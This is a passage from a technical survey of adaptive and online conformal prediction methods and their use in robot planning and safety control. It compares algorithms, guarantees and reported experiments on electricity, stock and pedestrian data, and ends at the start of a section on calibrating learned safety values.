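The long-run bound favours large steps. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, worked out what large steps cost in interval length. If the data are exchangeable, the right level never moves, and the updates only add noise around it. For small $\lambda$, the average length is then about

$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,Q''(1-\alpha),$$

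where $L_0$ is the length without any adaptation and $Q$ is the quantile function of the scores. The second derivative $Q''$ is usually positive, because high quantiles lie further and further apart. A level that is slightly too low therefore lengthens the interval by more than a level that is slightly too high shortens it. For normally distributed errors at $\alpha = 0.01$, a step size of 0.05 makes the intervals 3.4% longer.

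Adaptation improves coverage when errors are correlated. Zaffran and colleagues simulated a stream in which each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus noise. The intervals covered 72.6% of 500 outcomes without adaptation, 90% with a step size of $\lambda = 0.01$, and 92% with $\lambda = 0.05$. But larger steps produced more infinite intervals. The step size with the shortest average interval first rose and then fell as the correlation grew.

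In simulations, intervals covered too few outcomes when the method tried several step sizes and kept switching to the one with the shortest intervals so far, among those that had covered often enough. This happened because a step size that has done well with short intervals is slightly more likely to miss the next outcome.

### Running several step sizes at once

Zaffran and colleagues instead proposed AgACI (aggregated ACI), which runs many copies of the 2021 method with different step sizes and averages their intervals. The weights depend on each copy's pinball loss. For a score $s$ and a threshold $q$, this loss is

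$$\ell(s,q) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(s-q) & \text{if } s > q \text{ (a miss)},\\ \alpha(q-s) & \text{if } s \le q \text{ (a cover)}. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 9 for a threshold 10 cm too small and 1 for a threshold 10 cm too large. The average loss is smallest at the 90% quantile. Raising the threshold slightly from there adds 0.1 per centimetre to the loss on 90% of rounds and subtracts 0.9 per centimetre on the other 10%, so the two effects cancel.

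AgACI weights the lower and upper ends of the intervals separately, and replaces infinite ends with large finite ones so that it can average them. In one set of simulations, its coverage was above 89.8% at every strength of correlation. On French electricity prices for 2019, its coverage was slightly above the target, and its intervals were a little longer than those from a well-chosen single step size. Zaffran and colleagues left a proof of long-run coverage to future work.

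AgACI counts old losses as heavily as new ones, so it can be slow to notice that the environment has changed. Gibbs and Candès addressed this in 2022 with dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), which appeared in a journal in 2024. It applies the pinball loss to levels. After each round, the algorithm finds $\beta_t$, the highest level at which the set would still have covered the outcome. A copy with level $\theta$ then has the loss

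$$\ell(\beta_t,\theta) = \begin{cases} \alpha(\beta_t-\theta) & \text{if } \theta \le \beta_t,\\ (1-\alpha)(\theta-\beta_t) & \text{if } \theta > \beta_t. \end{cases}$$

Each of the $K$ copies updates its level from its own hits and misses. Its weight $w^i$ then changes in two steps:

$$\bar w^i = w^i e^{-\kappa\, \ell(\beta_t,\,\alpha_t^i)}, \qquad w^i \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\bar w^i + \frac{\sigma}{K}\sum_j \bar w^j .$$

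The first step shrinks the weight of copies with large losses, at a rate $\kappa$. The second takes a small share $\sigma$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all copies. The algorithm outputs the prediction set at the weighted average of the copies' levels.

Gibbs and Candès used eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128, and tuned the weights for windows of 500 rounds. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives $\kappa$ of about 2.8 and $\sigma$ of 0.001. A copy that misses with a level 0.1 too high loses about 22% of its weight in that round. The equal division keeps every copy above 1/8000 of the total weight, so a large-step copy that did badly in a calm period can regain influence soon after a shift.

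One simulation tested this directly by switching the mean of the data back and forth, first by a small amount, then by twenty times as much, then by the small amount again. AgACI was slow to raise its average step size in the middle phase and never lowered it in the last, where its coverage errors stayed large. DtACI adjusted both times. On unchanging data AgACI did slightly better, because DtACI keeps adjusting even then. The AgACI in this comparison averaged levels, whereas the original averages the ends of the intervals. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026), which uses both methods as benchmarks, makes the same substitution.

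### What the regret bound promises

The theory behind DtACI concerns regret, which is an algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison strategy chosen with hindsight. Gibbs and Candès compare the algorithm with any sequence of levels, including one that moves. In a window of $W$ rounds, with the weights tuned for that length, the average regret per round is at most

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{\log(KW)+2}{W}} + 4(1+\lambda_{\max})^2\sqrt{\frac{P+1}{W}},$$

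where $m$ is the root-mean-square loss of a copy drawn at random by weight, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest step size and $P$ is the total distance the comparison level moves within the window. Unlike the single-round theorem of 2021, this result needs no hidden Markov chain, and the model and calibration scores can change over time.

At practical window lengths, however, the bound is loose. The theorem requires the largest step size to be slightly above 1, which the list of step sizes satisfies if it continues doubling to 1.024. With that list, $W = 500$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and no shift, the bound is about 0.75. If past scores represent new ones well, always issuing an infinite set exceeds the best possible average loss by only 0.005, and always issuing an empty set exceeds it by 0.405. Both excesses are below the bound, so it rules out neither strategy, and the support for DtACI at this window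 length comes from its experiments.

DtACI also loses some long-run accuracy. Every copy satisfies the 2021 bound, but their weighted average may not, because it can miss on rounds when most copies cover. Gibbs and Candès prove that its expected miss rate converges to $\alpha$ if $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ shrink to zero. But shrinking them gives old losses more influence, which was the problem with AgACI. They recommend keeping both roughly constant and report that the resulting bias was too small to matter in their examples.

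### A rule that ignores the data

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a forecaster can achieve 90% coverage without any data. It can issue the set of all possible outcomes on nine rounds out of ten and the empty set on the tenth, so that it misses only on the tenth. The miss rate then stays within about $1/T$ of the target for any sequence of outcomes. This guarantee is tighter than the 2021 bound, even though the sets provide no information about the outcomes.

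The 2021 method can do something similar. Bastani and colleagues sorted the days in 20 years of stock returns by conformity score, an order in which split conformal prediction's intervals would never contain the true return. The 2021 method kept its long-run coverage by issuing the largest possible interval on most days.

A regret guarantee excludes the rule that ignores the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this with an example that fits the robot's stopping distances. Suppose the largest possible error is 100 cm and every actual error is 50 cm. The rule sets a threshold of 100 cm for nine rounds, with a loss of 5 each time, and a threshold of zero on the tenth, with a loss of 45, so its average loss is 9 per round. A constant threshold of 50 cm has no loss. The rule's regret therefore grows by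 an average of 9 per round, whereas the average regret of a method with a good regret bound shrinks towards zero. Coverage and regret guarantees don't imply each other, so a method needs a separate proof for each.

Bastani and colleagues chose a different remedy, multivalid coverage. They divide the range of possible thresholds into buckets and require coverage close to 90% among the rounds whose threshold fell in each bucket. The data-ignoring rule fails this test because its coverage is 100% on the rounds with the full set and zero on the rest. The user can also name groups of inputs, which may overlap, and the requirement then applies to every combination of bucket and group. For a robot, one group could be the moments when it is within half a metre of a shelf.

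Their algorithm, MVP, records whether each bucket has covered too often or too rarely. It looks for two neighbouring buckets with opposite records and picks a threshold at random from just above or just below the border between them. It uses the lowest threshold if every bucket has covered too often, and the highest if every bucket has covered too rarely. The proof holds even if an opponent chooses the data, but the scores must not pile up on single values, because then there may be no threshold that gives 90% coverage. Adding a little random noise to the scores prevents this.

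The coverage error for a bucket and group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds that fall in it, which is nearly the best possible rate. But the constant in front is large: with ten buckets and no separate groups, the bound for a bucket used 10,000 times still allows an error of more than 90 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues think the constant's rapid growth with the number of buckets and groups comes more from their proof than from the algorithm. In their stock experiment, MVP, unlike the 2021 method, achieved the target coverage in each of 20 overlapping groups of trading days. But MVP keeps records from the whole run, and in the simulations of Gibbs and Candès it did not keep up when the environment drifted or jumped.

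### Updating the threshold itself

Most methods from 2023 and 2024 update the threshold directly, $q_{t+1} = q_t + \lambda(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$, so the step size is in the units of the score. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* recommends starting with a tenth of the largest recent score. For the robot, whose largest calibration error was 58 cm, this gives $\lambda = 5.8$ cm. Each miss raises the threshold by 5.22 cm, and each covered step lowers it by 0.58 cm.

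With the same six errors as before (6, 11, 4, 40, 50 and 70 cm) and a threshold that again starts at 31 cm, the three covers lower the threshold to 29.3 cm and the three misses raise it to 44.9 cm. The level-based version had reached an infinite interval by then. If the errors stay at 70 cm, the threshold version misses five more times before its interval is wide enough. It avoids useless infinite intervals but recovers more slowly.

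With scores between 0 and $B$, no window can contain more than $(B+\lambda)/\lambda$ misses beyond its target number. At $\lambda = B/10$, the limit is 11. The user does not need to know $B$ to run the algorithm.

In a test on Amazon's share price, both versions reached very steady coverage with large step sizes. The level version did so by often producing infinite intervals, while the threshold version made much milder corrections. In 2026, theorists proved lower bounds on the penalty for such steady coverage.

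### Good performance in every window

A method can have small regret over a whole run and still perform badly for part of it. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of scores that equal 1 for the first half of a run and 100 for the second, where the best fixed threshold for the whole run suits at most one half. They therefore use strongly adaptive regret, which is the largest regret in any window of a given length, measured against the best fixed threshold for that window.

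DtACI can control this quantity for one window length, chosen beforehand. Its copies differ in step size and all run from start to finish. Bhatnagar and colleagues' algorithm, SAOCP, starts a new copy every round and gives it a limited lifetime, proportional to the largest power of two that divides the round number. In the simplest case, the copy that starts at round 12 runs for 4 rounds and the one that starts at round 16 runs for 16. Only about $\log_2 t$ copies are active at round $t$. After a sudden shift, some of them will have started recently and have no older updates to undo. Each copy's steps shrink as its updates accumulate. The algorithm averages the copies' thresholds, with weights based on their losses.

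For scores between 0 and $D$, the regret in any window of $W$ rounds is at most

$$15D\sqrt{W(\log T+1)},$$

for every window length at once. The growth rate in $W$ is close to the best possible, but the constant matters here too. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the bound is below the largest possible loss only for windows of more than about 2,800 rounds. To rule out the data-ignoring rule in the 50 cm example, it needs a run of about 385,000 rounds. Bhatnagar and colleagues also prove a coverage bound, but for a variant that picks one copy at random, and it depends on how smoothly the weights change.

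Their main experiment used series from the M4 forecasting competition. They tested each method on the last 120 points of each of 4,227 daily series, with a coverage target of 90%, and recorded the largest coverage error in any 20-point window. The averages with gradient-boosted decision trees as the forecaster were as follows.

| Method | Overall coverage | Median width | Worst error in 20 points |
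|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, updated online | 76.9% | 0.184 | 46.6 points |
| DtACI on levels | 84.6% | 0.169 | 30.8 points |
| DtACI on thresholds | 87.5% | 0.169 | 24.0 points |
| SAOCP | 86.9% | 0.162 | 21.3 points |

SAOCP had the smallest worst-window error and the narrowest intervals. But switching DtACI from levels to thresholds reduced worst-window error by 6.8 points, and moving to SAOCP reduced it by only another 2.7. Even with SAOCP, the worst window typically had about six misses, compared with a target of two.

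### Integral and forecasting terms

Engineers have long controlled machines with PID controllers, which correct a setting according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's expected change. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* applies the same idea to the threshold. Its general rule is

$$q_{t+1} = \hat q_{t+1} + r_t\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{err}_i-\alpha)\right).$$

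The sum is the number of misses to date in excess of the target. If $\hat q_{t+1}$ is zero and $r_t$ multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, the rule reduces to the plain threshold update, so that update is an integral controller. The paper replaces this linear function with a tangent function, which is fairly flat while the excess is small and rises to infinity as the excess reaches a limit, so that the next set must cover the outcome. As long as this limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the miss rate converges to $\alpha$, even if the scores are unbounded.

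The convergence can be very slow. The limit in the paper's curve grows like $t/\log t$, so the guaranteed gap shrinks only like $1/\log T$. If the user sets the curve for a ten-point tolerance over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee allows a miss rate of nearly 20% after those rounds. Bringing the guaranteed gap below five points with the same curve takes about 100 million rounds. Steadier coverage in practice depends on how the algorithm behaves well before it reaches the limit.

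The forecasting term $\hat q_{t+1}$ comes from a second model, the scorecaster, which predicts the next threshold from past data. If a robot's errors always grow as it approaches a shelf, a scorecaster can widen the interval before the first miss. Long-run coverage holds for any finite values the scorecaster predicts, because subtracting the forecast from both the score and the threshold leaves an ordinary integral controller working on the difference. A poor scorecaster can still make the sets larger and less stable, as happened in some of the tests on Amazon's share price.

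The clearest gain came in forecasts of half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster was a Transformer, a type of neural network, retrained only once a day. The scorecaster was a light statistical model refitted every half hour. The 2021 method covered 89.9% of outcomes and conformal PID control 90.1%. But the 2021 method's median interval was 0.426 wide, compared with 0.175 for PID control, and at least a tenth of the 2021 method's intervals were infinite. The forecaster's errors followed a regular pattern that the scorecaster could learn, and according to the paper, gains this large can be expected only when the forecaster has this kind of flaw.

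### Letting the steps shrink

In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that the threshold never settles when the step size is fixed, even if the data are independent draws from one distribution. If $\alpha$ is rational and the score function is fixed, the true coverage of the current set will be exactly zero infinitely often and exactly 100% infinitely often, because chance eventually produces a run of misses or covers long enough to push the threshold out of range.

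The theorem does not give the frequencies of the two extremes, an empty set and a set that covers everything, and they are far from equally likely. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Starting from the correct threshold of 0.9, three misses in a row produce a set that covers everything. Producing an empty set would take about 180 covers in a row, which has a probability below one in $10^{80}$.

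If the step size $\lambda_t$ shrinks at the right speed, the threshold converges to the correct quantile. Two conditions are enough, provided that this quantile is unique:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\lambda_t^2 < \infty .$$

The first condition lets the threshold move as far as it needs to reach its target, and the second limits the total effect of random misses, so the threshold eventually settles. The sequence $\lambda_t = t^{-0.6}$ meets both. The result also holds when the model is learning during the run, if its scores stabilize.

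For arbitrary data with scores between 0 and $B$, the miss rate after $T$ rounds is within $(B+\lambda_1)/(\lambda_T T)$ of the target. With $B = 1$ and step size $\lambda_t = t^{-0.6}$, the bound is five percentage points after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.2 for a fixed step size of 0.05.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates compared these two step sizes on the New South Wales electricity data. They used half of the 45,312 readings as the stream and the other half to estimate the true coverage of the set at each moment. Long-run coverage converged quickly to 90% with both step sizes, and the two curves were indistinguishable. The estimated coverage at each moment swung widely with the fixed step but stayed much closer to 90% with the shrinking one.

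In windows of 1,000 rounds, though, observed coverage was steadier with the fixed step. After a few chance misses, the fixed-step method produces a very wide set that is certain to contain the outcome, which brings the average back to 90%. Steady coverage over short windows can come from this overcorrection, so it does not show that the sets were the right size.

With shrinking steps, the algorithm responds slowly to a late shift. By round 10,000, the step size $t^{-0.6}$ has fallen to 0.004, and a miss raises the threshold by only 0.0036. If the scores then jump and the threshold has to rise by 0.2, the algorithm needs 56 misses in a row, compared with five for a fixed step of 0.05. The user can raise the step size again, but only once a person or an automatic detector suspects a shift. Long-run coverage still holds if these resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast between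 them.

### Which guarantee holds over which stretch

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* notes that, without any assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage on a particular round only by issuing infinite sets. Each method therefore makes a weaker guarantee, often over multiple rounds.

| Method | Guarantee | Stretch of time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgACI | None proved in 2022 | None | Experiments only |
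| DtACI | Pinball loss near that of a slowly moving level | Any window of one length, chosen beforehand | Any data |
| DtACI with shrinking $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ | Miss rate converges to $\alpha$ | Whole run | Any data |
| MVP | Miss rate near $\alpha$ for each threshold bucket and group | All rounds in that bucket and group | Bounded scores that do not pile up on single values |
| SAOCP | Pinball loss near that of the best fixed threshold | Every window of every length | Bounded scores |
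| Threshold update, fixed $\lambda$ | At most $(B+\lambda)/\lambda$ misses beyond the target number | Every window, including the whole run | Scores between 0 and $B$ |
| Conformal PID control, tangent curve | Miss rate converges to $\alpha$ | Whole run | Any scores |
| Shrinking steps | Miss rate converges to $\alpha$ | Whole run | Bounded scores |
| Shrinking steps on stable data | Threshold converges to the correct quantile | Each round, once the run is long enough | Independent draws from one distribution |

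## 2022 to 2025: from forecasting to planning and control

A robot's forecasts can change the events they describe, whereas forecasting a share's volatility does not change it. If the robot's prediction region around a pedestrian grows, the robot takes a wider path and the pedestrian may stop to let it pass, so the next forecast error will differ from the one that would have followed a smaller region. The robot must also act at every step, even when the region is infinite.

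### One tracker for each step ahead

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applied the 2021 method to motion planning. Its planner uses model predictive control, so at each step it computes actions for the next $H$ steps, carries out only the first, and plans again from fresh observations. A predictor forecasts the other agents' positions at each of those $H$ steps. Because forecasts usually get worse further ahead, the algorithm runs $H$ copies of the 2021 update, one for each step ahead, each with its own working level and error record.

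A forecast for ten steps ahead cannot be scored until ten steps later. The copy responsible for forecasts $\tau$ steps ahead therefore scores the one made $\tau$ steps ago for the present moment:

$$s_t^{\tau} = \lVert y_t - \hat y_{t-\tau}^{\,\tau} \rVert ,$$

where $y_t$ is the observed position and $\hat y_{t-\tau}^{\,\tau}$ is the old forecast of it. From these scores the copy computes a radius, and the planner must stay outside the required clearance plus that radius. With a clearance of 0.5 m and a three-step radius of 0.8 m, the planned position three steps ahead must be at least 1.3 m from the pedestrian's forecast position.

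The delay weakens the guarantee for every copy except the first. By the time a ten-step forecast can be scored, the copy has updated its radius several times, and it compares the error with the latest radius instead of the one the planner used. The two radii are the same only for one-step forecasts, so the long-run bound applies only to those. Dixit and colleagues note that the older errors would be a valid guide to the longer forecasts if the scores were independent and identically distributed. They accept that the scores are not, but still consider the radius a good measure. The delayed update that El Halabi and Brandt analysed in 2026 scores the set that was issued, which restores a guarantee but with a looser bound.

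### Why the bound survives the feedback loop

Split conformal calibration loses its guarantee when a robot's movements influence its prediction errors, but the 2021 bound still applies because it holds for every data sequence. The share of misses therefore converges to $\alpha$ whether pedestrians dodge, freeze or walk towards the robot.

However, the bound does not limit the size of the regions. If a swerving robot startles people and makes them harder to predict, the regions grow, the robot swerves more widely, and the errors grow again. The miss rate can still settle at $\alpha$, but with regions so large that the robot hardly moves.

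### From covered positions to collisions

Suppose the planner has found a path that satisfies its constraint, so the robot's next position is at least 0.5 m plus the radius from the forecast position. If the region covers the pedestrian, the forecast error is no larger than the radius, and the true distance is at least 0.5 m. The robot can therefore violate the clearance only when the region misses or when the planner finds no path:

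$$\text{violations} \le \text{misses} + \text{steps without a feasible plan}.$$

Dixit and colleagues assume that a feasible plan exists at every step. They then prove that the probability of keeping the clearance, averaged over $T$ steps, is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{\alpha_1+\lambda}{\lambda T}.$$

The true violation rate may be far below $\alpha$, because a miss does no harm if the pedestrian moves away from the robot or if the robot was far from the edge of the region. But $\alpha$ is a rate per step, and one collision can end a journey. At $\alpha = 0.05$ and 20 steps a second, the long-run bound allows an average of one violation every second. For a 30-second crossing with $\alpha_1 = \lambda = 0.05$, it allows 32 violations in 600 steps. No positive choice of $\alpha$ brings this number below one, because the first forecast can miss before the algorithm has seen any errors. If the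 robot tracked ten pedestrians separately at 5% each, up to half of all steps could contain a miss.

The coverage proof also conflicts with the requirement for a feasible plan, because it relies on regions that can grow until they contain every possible outcome, which may leave the planner no path. Dixit and colleagues cap the radius at the largest physically possible error. For a pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction, with ten forecasts a second, this cap is 0.4 m one step ahead and 4 m ten steps ahead. In a crowd, there may be no route that stays 4.5 m from everyone's forecast position.

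They tested the planner on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 throws at each target rate. At $\alpha = 0.025$ the planner found a feasible plan in 83.8% of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the figures were 80.9% and 100%. Two other ways of estimating the uncertainty, a bootstrap and an extended Kalman filter, gave feasible plans more often (in 87.4% to 97.6% of cases), and none of those plans led to a collision. But the adaptive method left less unnecessary space. At $\alpha = 0.025$, its average closest approach was about a fifth of the bootstrap's and just over half of the Kalman filter's. Dixit and colleagues blame the infeasible cases, which their success rates leave out, on sudden jumps in region size when the step size is too large. They suggest adding a backup controller.

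### Adjusting to losses instead of misses

The 2021 update reacts in the same way to a bad forecast for someone in the robot's path and for someone on the far side of the square. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replaced the miss indicator with any bounded loss that the user can measure after each round. Their method, rolling risk control, adjusts a caution parameter $c_t$:

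$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \lambda(\ell_t - r),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed loss and $r$ is the target average. More caution means a larger prediction set. With misses as the loss and $\alpha$ as the target, this is the familiar threshold update.

The average loss converges to $r$ on any data sequence if two conditions hold. When caution is high enough, the prediction set must contain all outcomes and the loss must be below $r$. When caution is low enough, the set must be empty and the loss must be above $r$. These conditions keep caution bounded for the same reason that the working level stays bounded.

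Feldman and colleagues applied this to a neural network that estimates the distance to every pixel in images of a road. The loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside their intervals, with a target of 20%. Over 2,000 frames, coverage averaged 80.00% and interval length averaged 18 metres. But in the central 50-by-50 pixels, coverage fell below 60% in 17% of frames. To correct this, they had to define these failures as a second loss, with its own caution parameter and a target of 10%. This lowered the failure rate to 9.9% and raised coverage of the whole image to about 85.6%.

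A loss can also depend on earlier rounds. Feldman and colleagues used a counter that rises by one at each consecutive miss and returns to zero at each cover. Summed over rounds, the counter adds 3 for three separate misses but $1+2+3 = 6$ for three in a row. If misses were independent at a 10% rate, the counter would average 1/9. On five real data sets, it averaged more than that when intervals were adjusted only for 90% coverage, because misses clustered. Adjusting for the counter brought its average down to 1/9 and still gave valid coverage. For a robot that can recover from one bad forecast but not from ten in succession, the counter's average is a more useful target than the miss rate.

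### When the most cautious setting is not safe

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, dispensed with prediction sets and applied the same update to decisions. For a robot in a crowd, the caution parameter is the weight that the planner gives to staying away from people. The robot can then ignore forecast errors that do not affect its route. (They number their settings in the opposite direction, with lower values more cautious.)

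A forecaster can always issue the set of all outcomes, but a machine may have no decision that is always safe. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the controller is eventually safe. There must be a caution level $c_{\text{safe}}$ and a number of rounds $K$ such that, if caution stays at or above $c_{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most $r$, whatever happens in them. For losses between 0 and 1 and a starting value $c_1$ no higher than $c_{\text{safe}}+\lambda$, they prove that

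$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t \le r + \frac{(c_{\text{safe}}-c_1)/\lambda + K}{T} \quad \text{for every } T \ge K.$$

Caution rises by less than $\lambda$ per round, so it would need more than $K$ rounds above $c_{\text{safe}}$ to pass $c_{\text{safe}} + K\lambda$. But over any $K$ such rounds the average loss is at most $r$, so caution ends no higher than it began. Caution therefore never passes that limit, and summing the updates gives the bound. Allowing $K$ to exceed 1 covers machines that cannot react at once. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and needs two seconds to stop has a $K$ of at least 20.

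The cart from the introduction shows how the assumption can fail. At 3 m/s and two metres from the wall, it crashes even under full braking. If every round after the crash has a loss of 1, no value of $K$ brings the average down to the target, and caution keeps rising with no effect. Standing still can fail too. If people in a busy corridor walk into a stopped robot in 20% of rounds and the target is 5%, caution rises by an average of $0.15\lambda$ a round, but the loss stays at 20%. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist, and that showing that one exists requires knowledge of the domain.

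The assumption is much easier to satisfy in the simulated factory, where a robot picks items from a conveyor belt and the controller sets the belt's speed. The share of failed grasps is proportional to the speed and reaches 20% at full speed, so a slow enough belt meets any target. The average failure rate over 1,000 simulations never exceeded the target of 5%, and the controller did as well as one given the right speed in advance.

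They also placed a virtual robot in an overhead video of pedestrians on Stanford's campus, taken from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The controller's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | None | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.06 m | Yes |
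| Avoids ACI regions, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.77 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.30 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.79 m | No |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.60 m | No |
| Always cautious | None | Never | 2.27 m | 6.29 m | No |

The planner that avoided ACI regions collided at all three step sizes tested. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the collisions to regions that grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time, or became so large that the robot had no path and stood still while pedestrians walked into it. The second problem is partly an artefact of the test, because the pedestrians were recorded and could not step around a virtual robot.

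The conformal controller was faster and, with a large enough step size, avoided collisions. But its guarantee concerns the average distance, which did not reliably indicate safety here. With a step size of 50, the controller comfortably met its two-metre target and still collided, and the planner that ignored people kept an even greater average distance. The comparison used only one video, with one start and one goal.

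### Switching beat learning

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of using a conformal margin to control a simulated car on a four-lane highway. They trained a fast policy, a safe policy, and a network that forecasts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, as a danger score between 0 and 1. The threshold update supplied a margin for the forecast's error. The first controller switched to the safe policy whenever the forecast plus the margin reached a fixed limit. The second was a single policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the forecast and the margin as inputs.

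The researchers trained the policies and the forecaster at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, then raised the top speed, which put the car in situations absent from training. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds, and the average durations were as follows.

| Controller | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s | 19.4 s | 13.3 s |
| Trained policy, forecast only | 32.7 s | 19.4 s | 20.3 s |
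| Trained policy, forecast and margin | 32.2 s | 25.0 s | 20.1 s |
| Switching rule | 38.7 s | 37.8 s | 34.9 s |

The margin helped the trained policy in the middle range but not in the widest one. Even with penalties for large margins added during training, the policy still performed worse than the switching rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that margins were always small in training, so the policy never learned what to do when one was large. The switching rule did not need this training because its designers had specified that a large margin meant handing over control.

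The switching rule succeeded partly by driving more slowly, averaging about 24 m/s in the middle range, compared with 32 m/s for the trained policy. A fairer test of the conformal margin kept the switching rule but replaced the margin with other uncertainty estimates, including an ensemble of five networks. At equal collision frequency, the conformal version drove faster than all of them. The coverage guarantee applies to the distance forecast, not to collisions, which still happened. The simulated car cannot go below 20 m/s, so even the safe policy cannot stop.

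The researchers also tested switching with a four-legged robot, which slowed down when a network predicted that its camera would lose track of its position. Adding the margin reduced tracking error compared with using the prediction alone, though it usually made runs slightly longer. They repeated each of the three routes only three times per condition.

### Margins inside barrier constraints

A control barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and limits how fast a machine may approach danger. At every moment the controller must satisfy

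$$\dot h + k h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $k$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $k = 0.5$ per second, a robot six metres away may approach at up to 3 m/s, and one a metre away at only 0.5 m/s. The distance can shrink but never reach zero. A solver picks the action closest to the task controller's choice that satisfies the constraint.

With a moving neighbour, $\dot h$ depends on the neighbour's velocity, which the robot has to predict, and the robot's own motion may also be noisy. To handle noisy motion, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, scored the error in the left-hand side of the constraint and subtracted an adaptive margin from that side. In simulations with up to 30 robots, repeated with 20 random seeds, the margin prevented collisions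 that occurred with the plain constraint. Their guarantee is weaker than these results. It uses the time-lagged scores of Dixit and colleagues, which they acknowledge do not assure coverage over the planning horizon. Their bound is also an average over that horizon, with a correction of $(\alpha+\lambda)/(H\lambda)$, which exceeds 12.5 percentage points for any step size at their usual $H = 8$.

Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, instead subtracted a caution parameter from the constraint and adjusted it as in conformal decision theory. Their loss measures how much looser the constraint was than it would have been with perfect forecasts, compressed to between −0.5 and 0.5. Setting a negative target therefore aims to keep the constraint stricter than necessary on average. They assume that forecast errors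 are bounded and that some action always satisfies the adjusted constraint. Their tests also used a virtual robot among recorded Stanford pedestrians.

| Target loss | Average loss | Frames in collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.395 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| −0.2 | −0.187 | 0 | 19.2 s |
| 0 | 0.008 | 4 | 19.2 s |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0 | 18.6 s |
| 0.4 | 0.401 | 18 | 14.6 s |
| No adaptation | n/a | 14 | 13.9 s |
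| No adaptation, perfect forecasts | n/a | 13 | 13.9 s |

The average loss stayed within 0.014 of every target, but the number of collision frames did not rise steadily with the loss. Huriot and Sibai say that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance. In the last row, the robot had perfect forecasts of where everyone would walk but still spent 13 frames in collision, because it did not exactly follow the safe velocity the solver chose. Coverage of other agents' positions therefore limits collisions only if the robot also carries out its plan. In a second scene, adaptation cut the collision frames from 13 to as few as 2, but at step sizes above 1 the solver sometimes found no action that satisfied the constraint.

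### Hidden changes in the machine

The machine's own behaviour can also change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) considers machines whose dynamics depend on a parameter the controller cannot observe, such as brake wear, which affects a cart's stopping distance. At each step, the shield puts an adaptive conformal region around the predicted next state and searches for actions that keep the whole region safe. If it finds none, it samples $N$ actions and takes the one with the highest safety score.

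The paper bounds the average cost if a safe action is available with probability $1-\epsilon_t$. A cost of 1 can stand for an unsafe step. If the region misses on 5% of steps and no safe action is available on another 10%, up to 15% of steps could be unsafe. If costs can exceed 1, the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible cost.

An adaptive region can correct for a changed parameter only while a safe action remains. The cart with worn brakes needs more than seven metres to stop from 3 m/s. If the first large prediction errors come when the cart is five metres from the wall, a wider region will correctly show that no action is safe, however many are sampled.

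## 2024 to 2026: calibrating a learned safety value before deployment

An adaptive region widens only after the machine has made errors, which can be too late. Before deployment, engineers can instead measure the errors of a learned safety value in a simulator or trial runs and set a fixed correction. If they test whole runs, they can also estimate the probability that a run contains no failure, which long-run coverage does not provide.

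### Testing a learned safe set

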